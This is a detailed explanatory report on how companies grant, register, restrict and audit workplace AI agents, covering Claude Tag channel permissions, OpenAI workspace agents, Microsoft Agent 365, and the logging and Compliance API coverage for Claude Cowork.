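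Anthropic suggests that administrators can match a channel's access to that of its least-privileged member. In a channel with a trainee, a salesperson and an engineer, this works if everyone can read the one resource the trainee has. Without the trainee, no member is the least privileged, because the salesperson can read the customer records but not the code, and the engineer the reverse. Matching the channel's access to the salesperson's would then expose the customer records to the engineer. The safe limit is the access that all members share, which can be less than any one member has.

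### Whether the check on the requester exists yet

Anthropic does not appear to have released this check. Its documentation of 3 December 2026 still describes everyone in a channel as having the same access. The release notes up to 12 November do not list the check either, although an entry for 5 November mentions unspecified "additional access controls" for Enterprise plans.

A company cannot easily build its own check on who is making a request. Some customers run a gateway, their own program that inspects the agent's requests before they reach internal systems. But Claude Tag's token usually names the channel and never the requester, according to Anthropic's *Identity token reference* (copy of 10 September 2026). The gateway could therefore refuse requests from the wrong channel, but it could not distinguish a trainee from a manager in the same channel.

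The gap seems to be closed for messages in Slack itself. Pluto Security tried to get Claude to read a private channel for someone who was not a member, including through search and the agent's memory. Every attempt failed, even where Claude belonged to the channel. The firm found the gap in the connected systems, where any member of a channel can use the agent's service accounts.

Enterprise customers can also restrict who may give Claude work. If the company in the example bars the engineer and the trainee, the number of gaps open to people who ask falls from nine to four, though the two can still read the answers. The restriction is easy to get wrong. All of Anthropic's built-in roles include the right to use Claude Tag, so the administrator has to create custom roles. The administrator also has to check for overlaps because, according to Anthropic, someone in several groups keeps that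 right if any of their roles grants it.

### How Claude Tag combines its grants

An administrator can give Claude Tag access through a bundle, which is a named set of connectors, code repositories, allowed web addresses, instructions, and plugins, which teach the agent how to use a tool or follow a process. A bundle can apply to all of Slack, to one workspace or to one channel. A channel gets everything set for Slack as a whole and for its workspace, plus whatever the administrator adds to the channel itself.

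Suppose a company gives all of Slack a connector for the file store, the sales workspace a read-only CRM credential, and the managers' private channel a CRM credential that also allows editing. In the private channel, Claude can use the file store and edit the CRM. Two CRM credentials apply there, and Anthropic says Claude uses the one set at the narrowest level, which here is the channel's. If the CRM rejects that credential, Claude does not try the other.

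The same rule lets an administrator reduce access in one channel by giving it a weaker credential than the workspace has. This does not work for repositories, because a channel's repository grants are always added to those from wider levels. If a bundle for all of Slack includes every repository, every channel gets them all, and removing a bundle from one channel removes only the repositories added there. To restrict access, the administrator has to remove the grant at the wider level and then add it back where people need it. Pluto Security found a connection set to "all repos", which let members of one channel reach unrelated production code through the agent.

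Two bundles at the same level can also hold different credentials for the same service. Administrators cannot choose which one Claude uses. Anthropic advises against this overlap because if administrators can't predict which credential Claude will use, security reviewers can't either.

Access tends to be wide by default. According to Anthropic, the first credential an administrator adds for a service on the main connectors page works in every workspace and channel as soon as they save it. They can limit it to one channel from the start by beginning on that channel's page or putting the connector in a bundle. Pluto Security found that the setup dialog preselected "Whole workspace (Recommended)".

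Access can change without an administrator changing the bundle. Anyone can join a public channel in most Slack workspaces, so attaching a bundle with access to the price agreements to one effectively opens them to the whole staff. An organisation's owner can also attach a bundle to every channel whose name fits a pattern, such as names starting with "inc-" for incident channels. Anyone who can rename a channel can then make it match, which gives new conversations there the bundle's access. Anthropic advises keeping powerful credentials in private channels and out of broad patterns.

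By default, Claude does not work in a channel that includes a guest, such as a contractor or client. With the setting "Channel only", it answers there, but without any bundles, repositories or instructions from the wider levels. According to Anthropic, guests can still have Claude use the connectors attached directly to that channel, so an administrator has to check those before allowing guests in.

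According to Anthropic's glossary, scheduled tasks run with the channel's access, not that of the person who set them up. In the example, the trainee could have Claude report on the price agreements every Monday. If Anthropic adds its planned check on the requester, it will still have to decide whose rights apply when a scheduled task runs without a requester.

The agent's memory can also carry information outside a bundle's limits. Claude can save notes from a public channel and then read them across the workspace. Pluto Security confirmed that Claude revealed a fact saved in one public channel to a user in another who had never been in the first. If Claude saves a note about a large customer's discount from a public sales channel, it may later mention the discount in a channel with no CRM connector. In the firm's tests, notes from private channels did not spread to public ones.

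### The same agent in ChatGPT and in Slack

OpenAI's workspace agents can reach apps through the user's own connection or a shared one, depending on where people use them. In ChatGPT, an agent can use the end user's connection if the app supports this. In Slack, it generally uses a shared connection, which may belong to the agent or to the person who built the agent. OpenAI says this is because Slack cannot pause a task while each user signs in.

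Suppose the manager builds an agent on their own connections and publishes it in the five-person channel. In ChatGPT, the trainee could use the agent to read only the sales spreadsheet. In Slack, the agent's answers to the trainee could also draw on the customer records and price agreements, because it reads them through the manager's connection. Channel members would gain access in six of the nine cases where a member lacks access to a source. The other three cases involve the code repository, which the manager cannot open.

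OpenAI gives administrators a separate permission for publishing agents with shared connections, so a company can let all its staff build agents but allow only a few to publish agents whose connections others can use. It makes sense to restrict this permission more tightly than building, because a builder with wide access can give much of that access to a whole channel without changing anyone's rights in the CRM.

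In Slack channels, Claude Tag can use delegated access through personal connectors if people have already connected their tools. Claude first asks for permission in a prompt that only the requester can see. Scheduled tasks cannot use these connectors. Anthropic says this feature is now on for every organisation on its Team plan, and that no setting turns it off for a whole organisation. To block a service, an administrator has to restrict the connector itself.

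This feature is easy to confuse with the planned check on the requester, but it has the opposite effect. The channel's own access stays in place, and the requester's is added to it:

E(r) = (A ∩ P) ∪ (U(r) ∩ C ∩ P)

The symbol ∪ means everything in either set, and P here covers the company's rules for both kinds of connector. The trainee can still ask about the price agreements through the agent's account, and the manager can now also bring private files into the channel. Claude screens results from personal connectors for sensitive content before posting them, but the screening does not depend on what the other people in the channel are allowed to see.

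### Files that were open all along

Delegated access limits an agent to the requester's permissions, but those may be wider than anyone intended. For example, suppose someone in HR saved a salary spreadsheet years ago in a folder that the whole company could open. Nobody in sales knew about it, so in practice it stayed private. When a sales trainee asks an agent what sales managers earn, the agent searches everything the trainee can open, finds the spreadsheet and quotes from it.

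Every permission layer has worked as designed here. The file store gave the trainee access four years ago, so the spreadsheet belongs to U(r). This mistake, called oversharing, predates the agent. People rarely find such a file because they would have to know where to look, but an agent can search thousands of documents for anything relevant to a question.

By default, Claude Tag can search all public Slack channels, even those it hasn't been added to. Staff could already read these channels, but few would have gone through hundreds of them to find one remark about a customer. An organisation's owner can limit the search to channels that Claude is in. Anthropic says most organisations can leave the wider setting on, and warns that the narrower one causes answers to miss context.

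If an administrator excludes the salary folder from the agent's search, its files remain open to anyone who browses the folder or uses a different tool. Correcting the sharing settings in the file store fixes the problem permanently. A company can look for overshared files before it launches an agent by running queries about salaries or planned redundancies from an ordinary employee's account.

The advantage of giving an agent its own account is that it starts with access to very little, whereas a long-serving employee has built up years of forgotten access. Anthropic tells administrators to share only the relevant folders with the agent's account. The agent may still be able to open files shared with the entire company if the file store counts its account as a member.

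### Generous access or least privilege

According to Anthropic, the teams that get the most out of Claude "grant it generous access from the start" and reduce it later if they need to. Anthropic's reason is that each connected system makes the others more useful. In the sales example, the CRM may show that a large customer's orders have halved, while a complaint in the support system and a late delivery in the order tracker explain why. An agent that can only access the CRM can report the fall but not explain it. It is also hard to predict which systems an agent will need for open-ended work, and each missing permission can hold up a task until an administrator responds.

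The principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security, is to give each account only the access its work requires. This limits the damage that mistakes, stolen credentials and prompt injections can do. The rule matters more for a shared agent than for an employee, because everyone in the channel can use the agent's access.

Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* agrees that an agent needs its own identity, but objects that Anthropic's approach encourages broad, lasting permissions by default. Curity, which sells identity software, wants an agent to receive access for one action and then lose it. Anthropic has said it plans to add this. Pluto Security recommends minimising the access that all channels share and using separate credentials for reading and writing.

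The post in which Anthropic recommends "generous access" also tells administrators to begin with a few channels, read the records of what the agent does, and extend access "one deliberate grant at a time". The company bases its case for generous access on its own use of Claude Tag and gives no figures for how much more a well-connected team achieves. The security firms earn money from customers who worry about access, and neither they nor Anthropic have measured the trade-off.

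In the five-person channel, giving the agent the sales spreadsheet exposes nothing new, because everyone can already read it. The customer records would become newly accessible to two people, the code repository to three and the price agreements to four. The company can freely give the agent anything that all members can already open. For everything else, it should ask whether the work justifies the exposure. The sales summary probably justifies exposing the customer records, but it doesn't need the price agreements.

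This count covers only who can read what, and the right to change data needs a stricter test. An agent that can delete customer records gives nobody a new right if all five members can already delete them, but one misunderstood request could remove thousands of records before anyone notices. Pluto Security therefore advises separate channels for reading and for acting, so that a busy discussion channel does not also hold credentials that can change the CRM.

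## How administrators register, restrict and retire agents

An administrator can only restrict an agent they know about. A company's sales team may have built one in an afternoon, a developer may run another in a cloud account, and somebody may have installed a third on a laptop. An agent registry is a central list of a company's agents, with their owners, access and status. For example, the sales team might build its agent in Copilot Studio, one of Microsoft's tools for building agents, and the company might manage it through Agent 365.

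### How the registry fills

Pozin and Baroudi (2026), in *What's New in Agent 365* on Microsoft's own blog, list what the registry can record about an agent, including its publisher, platform, owner and permissions, the data and tools it can use, and how much people use it. They say this eliminates blind spots. They concede in a footnote that some agents come with only some of these details, so an administrator may learn that an agent exists without learning what it can read.

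Administrators used to find agents in several places, including Entra and the Microsoft 365 admin centre. Microsoft has been merging these lists into Agent 365, which administrators open from the Microsoft 365 admin centre. Entra still manages identities and access rules, but its own console lists only agents that have an Entra agent identity. To see the full list, an administrator needs the AI Reader role but no particular licence. Restricting agents costs more. At launch, Agent 365 cost $15 a month for each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents, according to Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance*, published on 1 May 2026.

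Agents built with Microsoft's tools usually need little extra work. Foundry, its platform for developers, creates agent identities automatically, and administrators can set Copilot Studio to do the same, though that setting is labelled a preview. However, unpublished agents in one Foundry project share an identity, so Entra can't distinguish two drafts until somebody publishes them. Some older blueprints may also be missing from the registry until someone registers them.

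An administrator can connect another cloud platform to Agent 365, which then copies that platform's agents and their details into the registry. On 1 May this was in preview for Amazon's Bedrock and Google Cloud. According to Pozin and Baroudi, deletion is the first action that administrators can take on these agents from the registry, where the other platform supports it. Agent 365 copies agents only from connected accounts, so the registry won't include an agent that a developer runs in a separate Amazon account opened on a company card.

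Microsoft scans devices for unregistered agents using Defender, its security software, and Intune, its device management service. At launch, the scan covered only Windows computers and one agent, OpenClaw, which people install on their own machines. It was available only to customers in Microsoft's early-access programme, who could see which devices ran OpenClaw and block the common ways of starting it. Microsoft planned to add the coding agents Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, and from June to show which accounts and cloud resources each local agent could reach.

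This was a limited start compared with what Microsoft (2025) had advertised the previous November. Microsoft had promised "a complete view of all agents in your organization" and said the view would soon include unregistered agents, which it called "shadow agents".

### Sponsors, owners and managers

The sales agent's identity must have a sponsor, the person accountable for its purpose and continued existence. It can also have an owner, who looks after its technical side, and a manager. Microsoft sets out what each can do in the documentation for its cloud in China:

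| | Sponsor | Owner | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required when someone creates the agent identity | Yes | No | No |
| Can change the agent's credentials and settings | No | Yes | No |
| Can disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can request more access for the agent | Yes | Yes | For its user-like account |

A manager has less power over an agent than its sponsor or owner. Managers can see which agents report to them and request more access on an agent's behalf, but they can't change or remove the agent. If a company expects a sales manager to stop an agent when it misbehaves, it has to make them the agent's sponsor or owner.

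A sponsor should understand why the business needs the agent, but by default the person who creates an agent identity becomes its sponsor unless they name someone else or hold an administrator role for agents. A developer who sets up an agent for the sales team as a favour may therefore become accountable for work they know nothing about. A company can also make a whole group the sponsor, which gives every member the sponsor's rights. The agent then keeps a sponsor when one person leaves, but each member may assume that someone else is watching it.

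Guests, such as outside contractors, can also be sponsors and owners. A guest who owns a blueprint is a particular risk because a blueprint's owner can take over all its agents.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether a sponsor can switch a disabled agent back on. One passage reserves this for owners, while another lists it among the sponsor's rights. If the security team disables a sales agent during an investigation, for example, its sponsor might try to switch it back on to get the quarterly figures. A company can check whether this is possible by having a sponsor try it on a test agent.

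### Approval before publication

When the sales team submits its agent for wider use, the agent appears in the registry as a request. An administrator reviews what it can do, which data it reads and what permissions it requests, then publishes it to the company's agent store or rejects it. They can make it available to everyone, to nobody yet, or only to chosen people and groups, such as the northern sales team.

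Agent 365 also has policy templates, which combine existing rules from Entra and Microsoft's other security products. An administrator can apply one template to every sales agent during approval instead of having to remember each rule.

OpenAI relies more on deciding in advance who may publish. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* (copy of November 2026) describes four permissions that administrators can give to different roles:

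- Use agents, which covers browsing and running them.
- Build agents, which includes editing and duplicating them.
- Publish agents in the company's directory.
- Publish agents that use a shared connection or the builder's own connection.

OpenAI left workspace agents off by default for Enterprise customers at launch. The publishing permission covers the directory, but builders can also share an agent through a link that works for anyone in the organisation. A company therefore can't tell from the directory alone which agents its staff use.

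Restricting who can publish an agent also does little to control who can change it later. The agent's owner can invite colleagues as editors, who can rewrite its instructions and publish new versions. If the owner shares it with a group, anyone who later joins the group automatically gets the same access. For agents in Slack, only the owner can add or update the agent's apps, but an editor could still change the instructions of an agent that already has access to the CRM.

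Turning off a permission in one role may not take it away from a person. Since 13 August 2026, ChatGPT members have kept a permission if any of their ordinary roles grants it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. Claude Tag follows the same rule. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* explains that custom roles control features, while built-in roles such as Admin and Owner determine what someone can administer.

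### Blocking an agent that becomes risky

An agent that was safe at approval can become dangerous later, for example if an attacker steals its blueprint's credential. Conditional Access, a part of Entra, can check an agent against the company's rules when it requests a token. Microsoft provides a template that blocks agent identities Entra rates as high-risk. If the sales agent gets that rating, Entra automatically refuses its next request for a CRM token.

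With delegated access, the company's existing rules for the requester also apply to the agent. If Entra flags a sales manager's account as compromised, a rule can block the agent working on the manager's behalf.

On 1 May, Conditional Access was generally available for agents with delegated access but still in preview for agents acting under their own identity. The sales agent acts under its own identity when it runs on a schedule with nobody signed in, which is when an automatic block is most useful. Microsoft requires one Entra licence for the access rules and a more expensive one for the risk ratings.

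The block depends on an accurate rating. An agent that follows a prompt injection may read the same customer records as usual, at the usual time of day, and its sign-in may look normal. A token that the agent already has may also keep working until it expires. If the agent uses an API key that the CRM issued, it never asks Entra for a token, so Entra can't block that access.

### When a sponsor leaves or an agent falls idle

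Microsoft writes that when an agent's sponsor leaves the company, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager, so someone is always accountable for the agent. Elsewhere it presents the transfer as a template for a lifecycle workflow, a set of steps that Entra carries out when someone changes jobs or leaves. The template also covers sponsors who move to another role within the company. Administrators should therefore check that a workflow is in place before relying on the automatic transfer.

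The transfer records a new sponsor in the registry, but that person may not know what the agent does. A department head who inherits thirty agents from three people who left is accountable for them mostly in name. The workflows can notify managers and co-sponsors before a change, which at least gives the departing sponsor a chance to explain what the agent does.

Expiring access gives the new sponsor a reason to look. An administrator can grant the sales agent its permissions through an access package, a bundle of group memberships, application permissions and Entra roles that can have an end date. Suppose the package expires on 30 June:

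1. As the date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor.
2. If the company's policy allows it, the sponsor can ask for an extension, which may go to approvers again.
3. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access on 30 June.

This works well for agents that everyone has forgotten, because the company doesn't need to notice them. It can also stop an agent that people still need. If the sponsor overlooks the notice, the sales team may find out only in July, when the quarterly summary fails to arrive. A missing summary is usually a smaller problem than a forgotten agent with access to every customer record. But for an agent that pays invoices, the company might want a second sponsor.

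The expiry covers only access that came through the package. A separate key to the CRM stays valid until somebody withdraws it there.

Pozin and Baroudi say rules in Agent 365 could, for example, expire inactive agents. But the rules they list as available at launch only deployed Microsoft's own agents and found new owners for ownerless agents made in Agent Builder, a simpler tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot.

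Changing an agent's owner can also expose data. According to Microsoft, the new owner gets any files that the previous owner uploaded to the agent, and the previous owner loses all access. If a sales director uploaded a confidential pricing file to an agent, an administrator who reassigns that agent to a junior colleague also gives them the file.

### Retiring the agent

When a sales team no longer needs its agent, an administrator can block it, disable its identity or delete it. Blocking a Copilot Studio agent makes it unavailable in Copilot and in other Microsoft products such as Teams and Outlook. Blocking an agent built in Foundry or SharePoint affects only Copilot Chat, so an administrator who sees a Foundry agent marked as blocked could wrongly assume that it has stopped working everywhere.

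Disabling the agent's identity in Entra goes further because it stops the agent from getting new tokens under that identity. A sponsor can disable or "soft-delete" the identity, and an owner can later restore a soft-deleted one. Only an owner or a suitable administrator can delete it permanently.

Deleting an Agent Builder agent from the Microsoft 365 admin centre permanently removes the agent, its files and the storage container that held them. The change can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone who had access, but people can't use the agent in the meantime. OpenAI also describes deletion of a workspace agent as permanent. Notion, a maker of workplace software, instead keeps a deleted agent's setup so that administrators can recover it, according to its *Manage Custom Agents with the Admin API*.

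It is safer to disable the sales agent first and delete it some weeks later. If a customer complains in the meantime about an email it sent, the company still has the agent's instructions and files. The administrator should also revoke its keys to the CRM and the file store, since removing the agent from a list may not close its accounts in other companies' systems.

### OpenAI's and GitHub's consoles

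In its April launch post, *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promised administrators a view of every agent in the organisation "soon". In October, OpenAI's *Managing your tenant in Admin Console* described an area where authorised administrators could review workspace agents, their activity, connected apps, schedules and memory files. Seeing the memory files is useful because an agent's notes can outlast the task that produced them. Administrators can also unpublish or delete agents from the console. OpenAI offers more detail through its Compliance API, an interface that gives other software the full configuration of every agent.

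What an administrator can see depends on their role. In OpenAI's system, a customer's global admins manage identity across the organisation but don't automatically have access to every ChatGPT workspace in it, so a company with separate workspaces for Europe and America may need an administrator in each to check all its agents.

Workspace agents are only one way to automate work in ChatGPT. During August and September, OpenAI added scheduled tasks that colleagues can share, tasks that start when an email or Slack message arrives, tasks maintained by a team, and service accounts for its coding agent, Codex. These features have their own controls. An administrator who wants to know what runs in the company without a person starting it has to check them as well as the list of workspace agents.

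GitHub made its equivalent agent controls generally available in February 2026. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* describes a separate role for AI administrators, which lets them manage agents without controlling everything else. Companies can define their own coding agents in files and use a rule to protect those files from edits. They can also keep every version of the files, so changes to an agent's instructions are recorded in the same way as changes to program code.

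GitHub's console shows agent sessions from the last 24 hours, so an agent that works once a month will usually be missing from the list. Administrators have to use the audit log for longer histories.

Disabling Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's own coding agent, does not disable Claude or Codex on GitHub, according to GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises*. Each agent has its own setting. A company can enable Copilot cloud agent for a group of organisations that share a label, such as a region or a compliance tier, but GitHub checks the labels only once. If an organisation's label later changes from "standard" to "restricted", the organisation keeps the agent until someone changes the setting.

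### Agents that stay off the list

A salesperson might connect a personal AI agent to their work mailbox to draft replies. If the company lets staff approve outside applications themselves, this can take one click on a consent screen. The agent runs on its vendor's servers, so a scan of the salesperson's laptop won't find it. Entra would normally record the permission, but it may list the agent among hundreds of other applications without identifying it as an agent. The company can search for such permissions and withdraw them, or require an administrator's approval for new ones.

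OpenAI gives global admins a similar control over outside applications that connect to ChatGPT. The External access page lists the members currently connected to each application, but not past connections. Admins can also restrict what each application can access. Blocking sign-in stops new sign-ins immediately, but an existing token used only for identification can remain valid for up to an hour, and the application may keep its own session open for longer.

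Local agents pose a different problem because they do much of their work on the user's computer. GitHub writes that agents running in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, "are not managed through GitHub at all". According to the same page, administrators can turn off agent mode in code editors' chat, and a settings file can stop people from letting Copilot run every command without asking. These controls limit some of what developers can do, but they don't give the company a list of the local agents in use.

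Microsoft can also inspect network traffic from local agents and restrict the websites they contact. This requires its network software on the device, so it doesn't help with a contractor's own laptop.

Agents from another vendor may have a complete entry in that vendor's console but none in the company's main registry. Unless the company has linked Claude Tag to Agent 365, for example, administrators may see no sign of it there, and it appears in the CRM only as an ordinary service account. Microsoft's preview of Entra identities for OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents could narrow this gap. Until then, a company that uses several vendors has several registries to compare.

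Microsoft's figure of more than 50 million registered agents does not show how many are unregistered. A company can get a better idea by checking what has access to its data. In the sales example, an administrator would list every account, key and approved application that can open customer records, then ask who uses each one. This would reveal any that belongs to an unregistered agent, even if no scan could find the agent itself. It would not reveal an agent that uses an employee's own login, because its access looks the same as the employee's.

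### An agent that does the administration

Agents are starting to take over some of this work. OpenAI's *Introducing the Admin plugin for ChatGPT Work and Codex* (25 August 2026) describes a plugin that lets administrators manage their ChatGPT workspace by asking for changes in a conversation. It can add and remove members, change groups, control access to features and models, and raise or lower spending limits. For example, an administrator could ask why a salesperson can't build agents, then tell the plugin to fix it.

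The plugin can also handle routine requests by itself. For example, if a company decides that anyone in sales operations may use a certain feature, the plugin can grant access to people in that group who request it and send other requests to a person.

OpenAI limits the plugin to the rights of the administrator who uses it, and the plugin has to follow the workspace's policies and approval requirements. It turns each instruction into one of a fixed set of supported actions, then reports whether the action succeeded and what changed. Administrators can review changes with a broader impact before they take effect.

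Limiting the plugin to the user's own rights protects less here than with ordinary delegated access, because an administrator's rights may cover the entire workspace. If the plugin misunderstands a request, it could give hundreds of people permission to build agents without exceeding those rights. A company can reduce this risk by having people use the plugin from accounts with narrower administrative roles. It can also limit automatic approval to requests that depend on simple facts, such as department membership. A person should judge any request that depends on the reason given, because the requester could write that reason to persuade the agent.

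OpenAI offers little evidence so far on how often the plugin makes mistakes. The main testimonial comes from OpenAI's own head of IT. The company also reports that automated workflows resolved about 45% of its internal IT tickets, but that figure is for a separate support agent in Slack and doesn't show how many of the resolutions were correct.

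## What the platforms record

A registry entry shows who is responsible for an agent and what it is allowed to access, but not what it did at a given time. Administrators need activity records for that. Vendors keep several kinds, which differ in how detailed they are and who can view them.

### Four kinds of record

Usage statistics show how much people use an agent and what it costs. In April 2026, Anthropic added Cowork sessions and active users to its dashboard for administrators, and its Analytics API now gives figures for each user and counts how often people use connectors. OpenAI counts the runs and unique users of each workspace agent. These figures will show if a sales agent that normally runs four times a day ran four hundred times, but not which customers' records it opened.

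An audit event is a single entry in an audit log. Anthropic's *Compliance API* (copy of 10 November 2026), which documents the interface for retrieving a company's records, gives a sample event for a new chat. The event contains the time, the user's email address and IP address, and the IDs of the chat and its project, but not the text of the chat. Other events on Anthropic's list record that someone created an API key, that an administrator approved a request for a connector, or that an Anthropic employee opened the customer's data. Audit events can help an administrator find out who connected the CRM, but not how a customer's discount ended up in a summary.

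A session transcript contains the requester's prompts, the agent's replies, and each tool call (a single use of a tool, such as one search in the CRM) with its result. An investigator can read it to see what the requester asked for, what the CRM returned and how the agent used it.

The CRM and the file store also keep their own logs. If a transcript contains a request to change a customer's phone number, the CRM's log shows whether the number changed and which account changed it. How much a log shows about the agent depends on the system. When Slackbot, Slack's built-in assistant, opens a file or edits a document on a user's behalf, Slack adds extra context to the log entry, according to Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions*. In a system that adds no such context, the entry identifies only the account.

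Telemetry can include parts of the first three, but the vendor's software sends the events to the customer while the agent works, and the customer stores them.

### One task as a series of events

Suppose the sales manager assigns the quarterly summary to Claude Cowork on their own computer. The manager has connected a folder of sales files, and Cowork can search the CRM through a connector. The table shows a shortened, invented run. Most of the field names come from Anthropic's *Monitoring* (copy of June 2026). The last column lists what the company loses if it keeps only metadata.

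| Time | Event | Metadata | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | `user_prompt` | `prompt_length`: 63 | `prompt`: "Summarise northern sales and flag large customers who may leave" |
| 09:00:06 | `tool_decision` | `decision`: accept; `source`: user_temporary | |
| 09:00:08 | `tool_result` | `success`: true; `duration_ms`: 1840; `tool_result_size_bytes`: 48210 | `tool_parameters`: CRM connector, search customers; `tool_input`: region = north |
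| 09:00:14 | `tool_result` | `tool_name`: Read; `success`: false | `tool_input`: price-agreements.xlsx; `error`: permission denied |
| 09:00:21 | `api_request` | `input_tokens`: 16200; `cost_usd`: 0.09 | |
| 09:00:22 | `assistant_response` | | The text of the summary |

Every event also includes the manager's email address, the paths of the connected folders, a session ID and a `prompt.id`. The `prompt.id` is the same on all six rows because one prompt set off all the activity. There is no field for an agent identity. The record lists the manager as the user and "cowork" as the software.

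With metadata alone, an administrator can see that the manager approved a tool call, that the call returned about 48 kilobytes, and that Cowork then failed to read a file. The metadata doesn't identify the file, the connector used for the call or the connector's operation, so the administrator can't tell whether the 48 kilobytes came from the CRM or some other system.

Turning on content capture fills in the last column but doesn't show which customers' records the CRM returned. Cowork's telemetry records only the size of a tool's result and whether the tool succeeded, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* (copy of 13 November 2026). Anthropic also truncates long inputs. In June, it cut any single piece of text in a tool's input after 512 characters and the whole input at about 4,000.

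An administrator who counts every "accept" as a human approval will overestimate how much people checked, because some approvals are automatic. In the table, "user_temporary" records a person's one-off approval, and "config" means that a setting decided. Cowork also has a mode called "Automatically approve", in which a classifier, a separate program that judges each action, can allow or block a tool call. According to Anthropic (copy of 24 November 2026), the classifier's decisions also appear as "config". A further field, `classifier_verdict`, shows that the classifier was involved, but older versions of the desktop app don't send it.

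### What Cowork sends, and when

Cowork exports nothing until an administrator enters the address of a collector, the program that receives the events and passes them to a SIEM or another store. Export is available on the Team and Enterprise plans. Besides the five event types in the table, Cowork exports `api_error` events for failed requests to the model. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* (copy of 21 November 2026) describes the export as a real-time stream.

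Content capture is off by default. To turn it on, a company uses its device management software to deploy a setting called `otlpContentCapture` to each computer. The setting has separate categories for prompts, responses and tool details. In current versions, selecting prompts also captures responses by default.

Anthropic's documentation used to be inconsistent about this default. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide updated on 14 September, describes one August page that listed prompt text as part of events and another that listed only metadata. According to both November pages, the default is metadata only, but some older versions of the app send content when nobody has configured the setting. A company with mixed versions could therefore collect prompts from some employees and not others. Anthropic advises setting the value to an empty list, which turns content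 off in every version that supports the setting.

The log always includes users' email addresses and the paths of connected folders, because these count as metadata. A folder called "redundancies-2027" would therefore show up in it. The log also includes error messages from the model's interface, which Anthropic warns sometimes repeat part of the request.

Through telemetry, the company can get only metadata, not content, from Cowork sessions that people start on the web or in the mobile app and from scheduled tasks in the cloud. Where a company has merged Cowork with ordinary chat, the same applies to chats that Claude moves into the cloud. This is most awkward for scheduled tasks, because nobody is watching while they run. If a sales summary runs every Monday at six, the telemetry will show that Cowork called tools and whether the calls worked, but not what it requested from them.

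A log can also be empty even though the agent has been working. According to Harmonic Security, company computers with a version of the app older than 1.22209.3 send no telemetry for cloud sessions and give no error. A collector that accepts only gRPC, a common way of sending telemetry, also receives nothing, because Cowork falls back to a different method. An administrator can catch both problems by running a known task on each type of computer and checking that its events arrive.

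Other security software is unlikely to fill these gaps. According to Harmonic Security, Anthropic says that security tools on a computer can't see inside the virtual machine that Cowork uses or observe cloud sessions.

### What OpenTelemetry standardises

Cowork sends its events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many companies already use to monitor ordinary software. OpenTelemetry has three kinds of signal, and Anthropic lists what each contains for Claude Code. Metrics count quantities such as tokens or cost. Log events are individual records, like the rows in the table above. A trace follows one request from start to finish, with a timed entry, called a span, for each model request and tool call. In the example, a trace would show that the CRM search took just under two of the twenty seconds.

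The OpenTelemetry project also has naming conventions for generative AI, which in 2025 it still marked as under development. They give standard names to operations, such as invoking an agent or executing a tool, and to details such as the agent, the model, the tool and the number of tokens. For example, the tool's name goes in `gen_ai.tool.name` and the requested model in `gen_ai.request.model`. Recording prompts and responses is optional.

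Cowork calls these fields `tool_name` and `model`. A product can therefore support OpenTelemetry without following its conventions for AI. The same collector can receive events from products that follow the conventions and products that don't, but a SIEM rule that matches on `gen_ai.tool.name` will miss every Cowork event until somebody maps one set of names to the other.

### How Cowork got a compliance record

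In spring 2026, telemetry was nearly all that a company could collect centrally about Cowork. Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, as archived on 27 March, said audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports left out Cowork activity. Cowork kept its conversation history on users' computers, where administrators could not manage or export it. Anthropic told companies that needed audit trails for compliance not to enable Cowork for regulated work, and said telemetry did not replace audit logging.

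Cowork still had this gap when it became generally available on 9 April. On 21 May, Anthropic announced 28 integrations between the Compliance API and other companies' security tools, but its *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) describes the available content as chats, uploaded files and projects.

Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, dates the first interface for session transcripts to 11 August. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, a beta for Enterprise customers covered Cowork on the desktop, web and mobile, and Claude Code on users' computers. The beta excluded Claude Code on the web, Claude Code accessed through Anthropic's developer platform, and sessions that run on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

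Enterprise customers can now use Anthropic's Compliance API to retrieve what people asked Cowork, what it answered, and its tool calls with their results. Harmonic Security dates general availability to 26 August, and Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* (copy of 29 October 2026) describes the interface as stable for Cowork. Session transcripts are not available to Team customers because they require an Enterprise plan. If a Team customer's staff schedule Cowork tasks in the cloud, its administrators can't get the content from either telemetry or the Compliance API.

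The older audit log remained separate, and the file that administrators download from it contained no Cowork events when Harmonic Security checked in September. Harmonic Security also wrote that organisations using Anthropic's configuration for American health data captured no sessions from users' computers. By 29 October, Anthropic's documentation described 30 days of storage for Cowork and Claude Code sessions in those organisations.

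Anthropic records a session on a user's computer when its requests reach Anthropic's servers. The transcript shows what the user asked Claude to do and what Claude returned, but not everything that happened on the computer. If Cowork runs a script that tidies a folder, the transcript can contain the command and whatever the script printed. It won't list the files the script deleted unless the script printed their names or Claude checked afterwards.

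A transcript also leaves out the model's reasoning and the system prompt, the standing instructions given to it before the user's request. Images and PDFs don't appear either. If Cowork opens a customer's contract as a PDF on the manager's computer, the reviewer sees a placeholder. By default, Anthropic cuts off each tool input and each text entry in a tool result at 10,000 bytes. The CRM search in the invented example returned 48,210 bytes, so a reviewer might see only about a fifth of it. The reviewer can request up to about a megabyte instead, and should do so before concluding that a customer's record wasn't in the results.

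According to Anthropic, sessions on users' computers are recorded only while the Compliance API is on, and so are nearly all audit events in its Activity Feed. If a leak begins in a session on a manager's laptop and the company turns on the API only afterwards, it will find no transcript of that session. This is a strong reason for an Enterprise customer to turn on the API before giving anyone access to Cowork.

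Hyrax objects that these logs can't confirm whether an agent's access was legitimately granted. That is correct, but it is a lot to expect from a transcript, since the grant itself should be in the records of the identity provider or the connected system.

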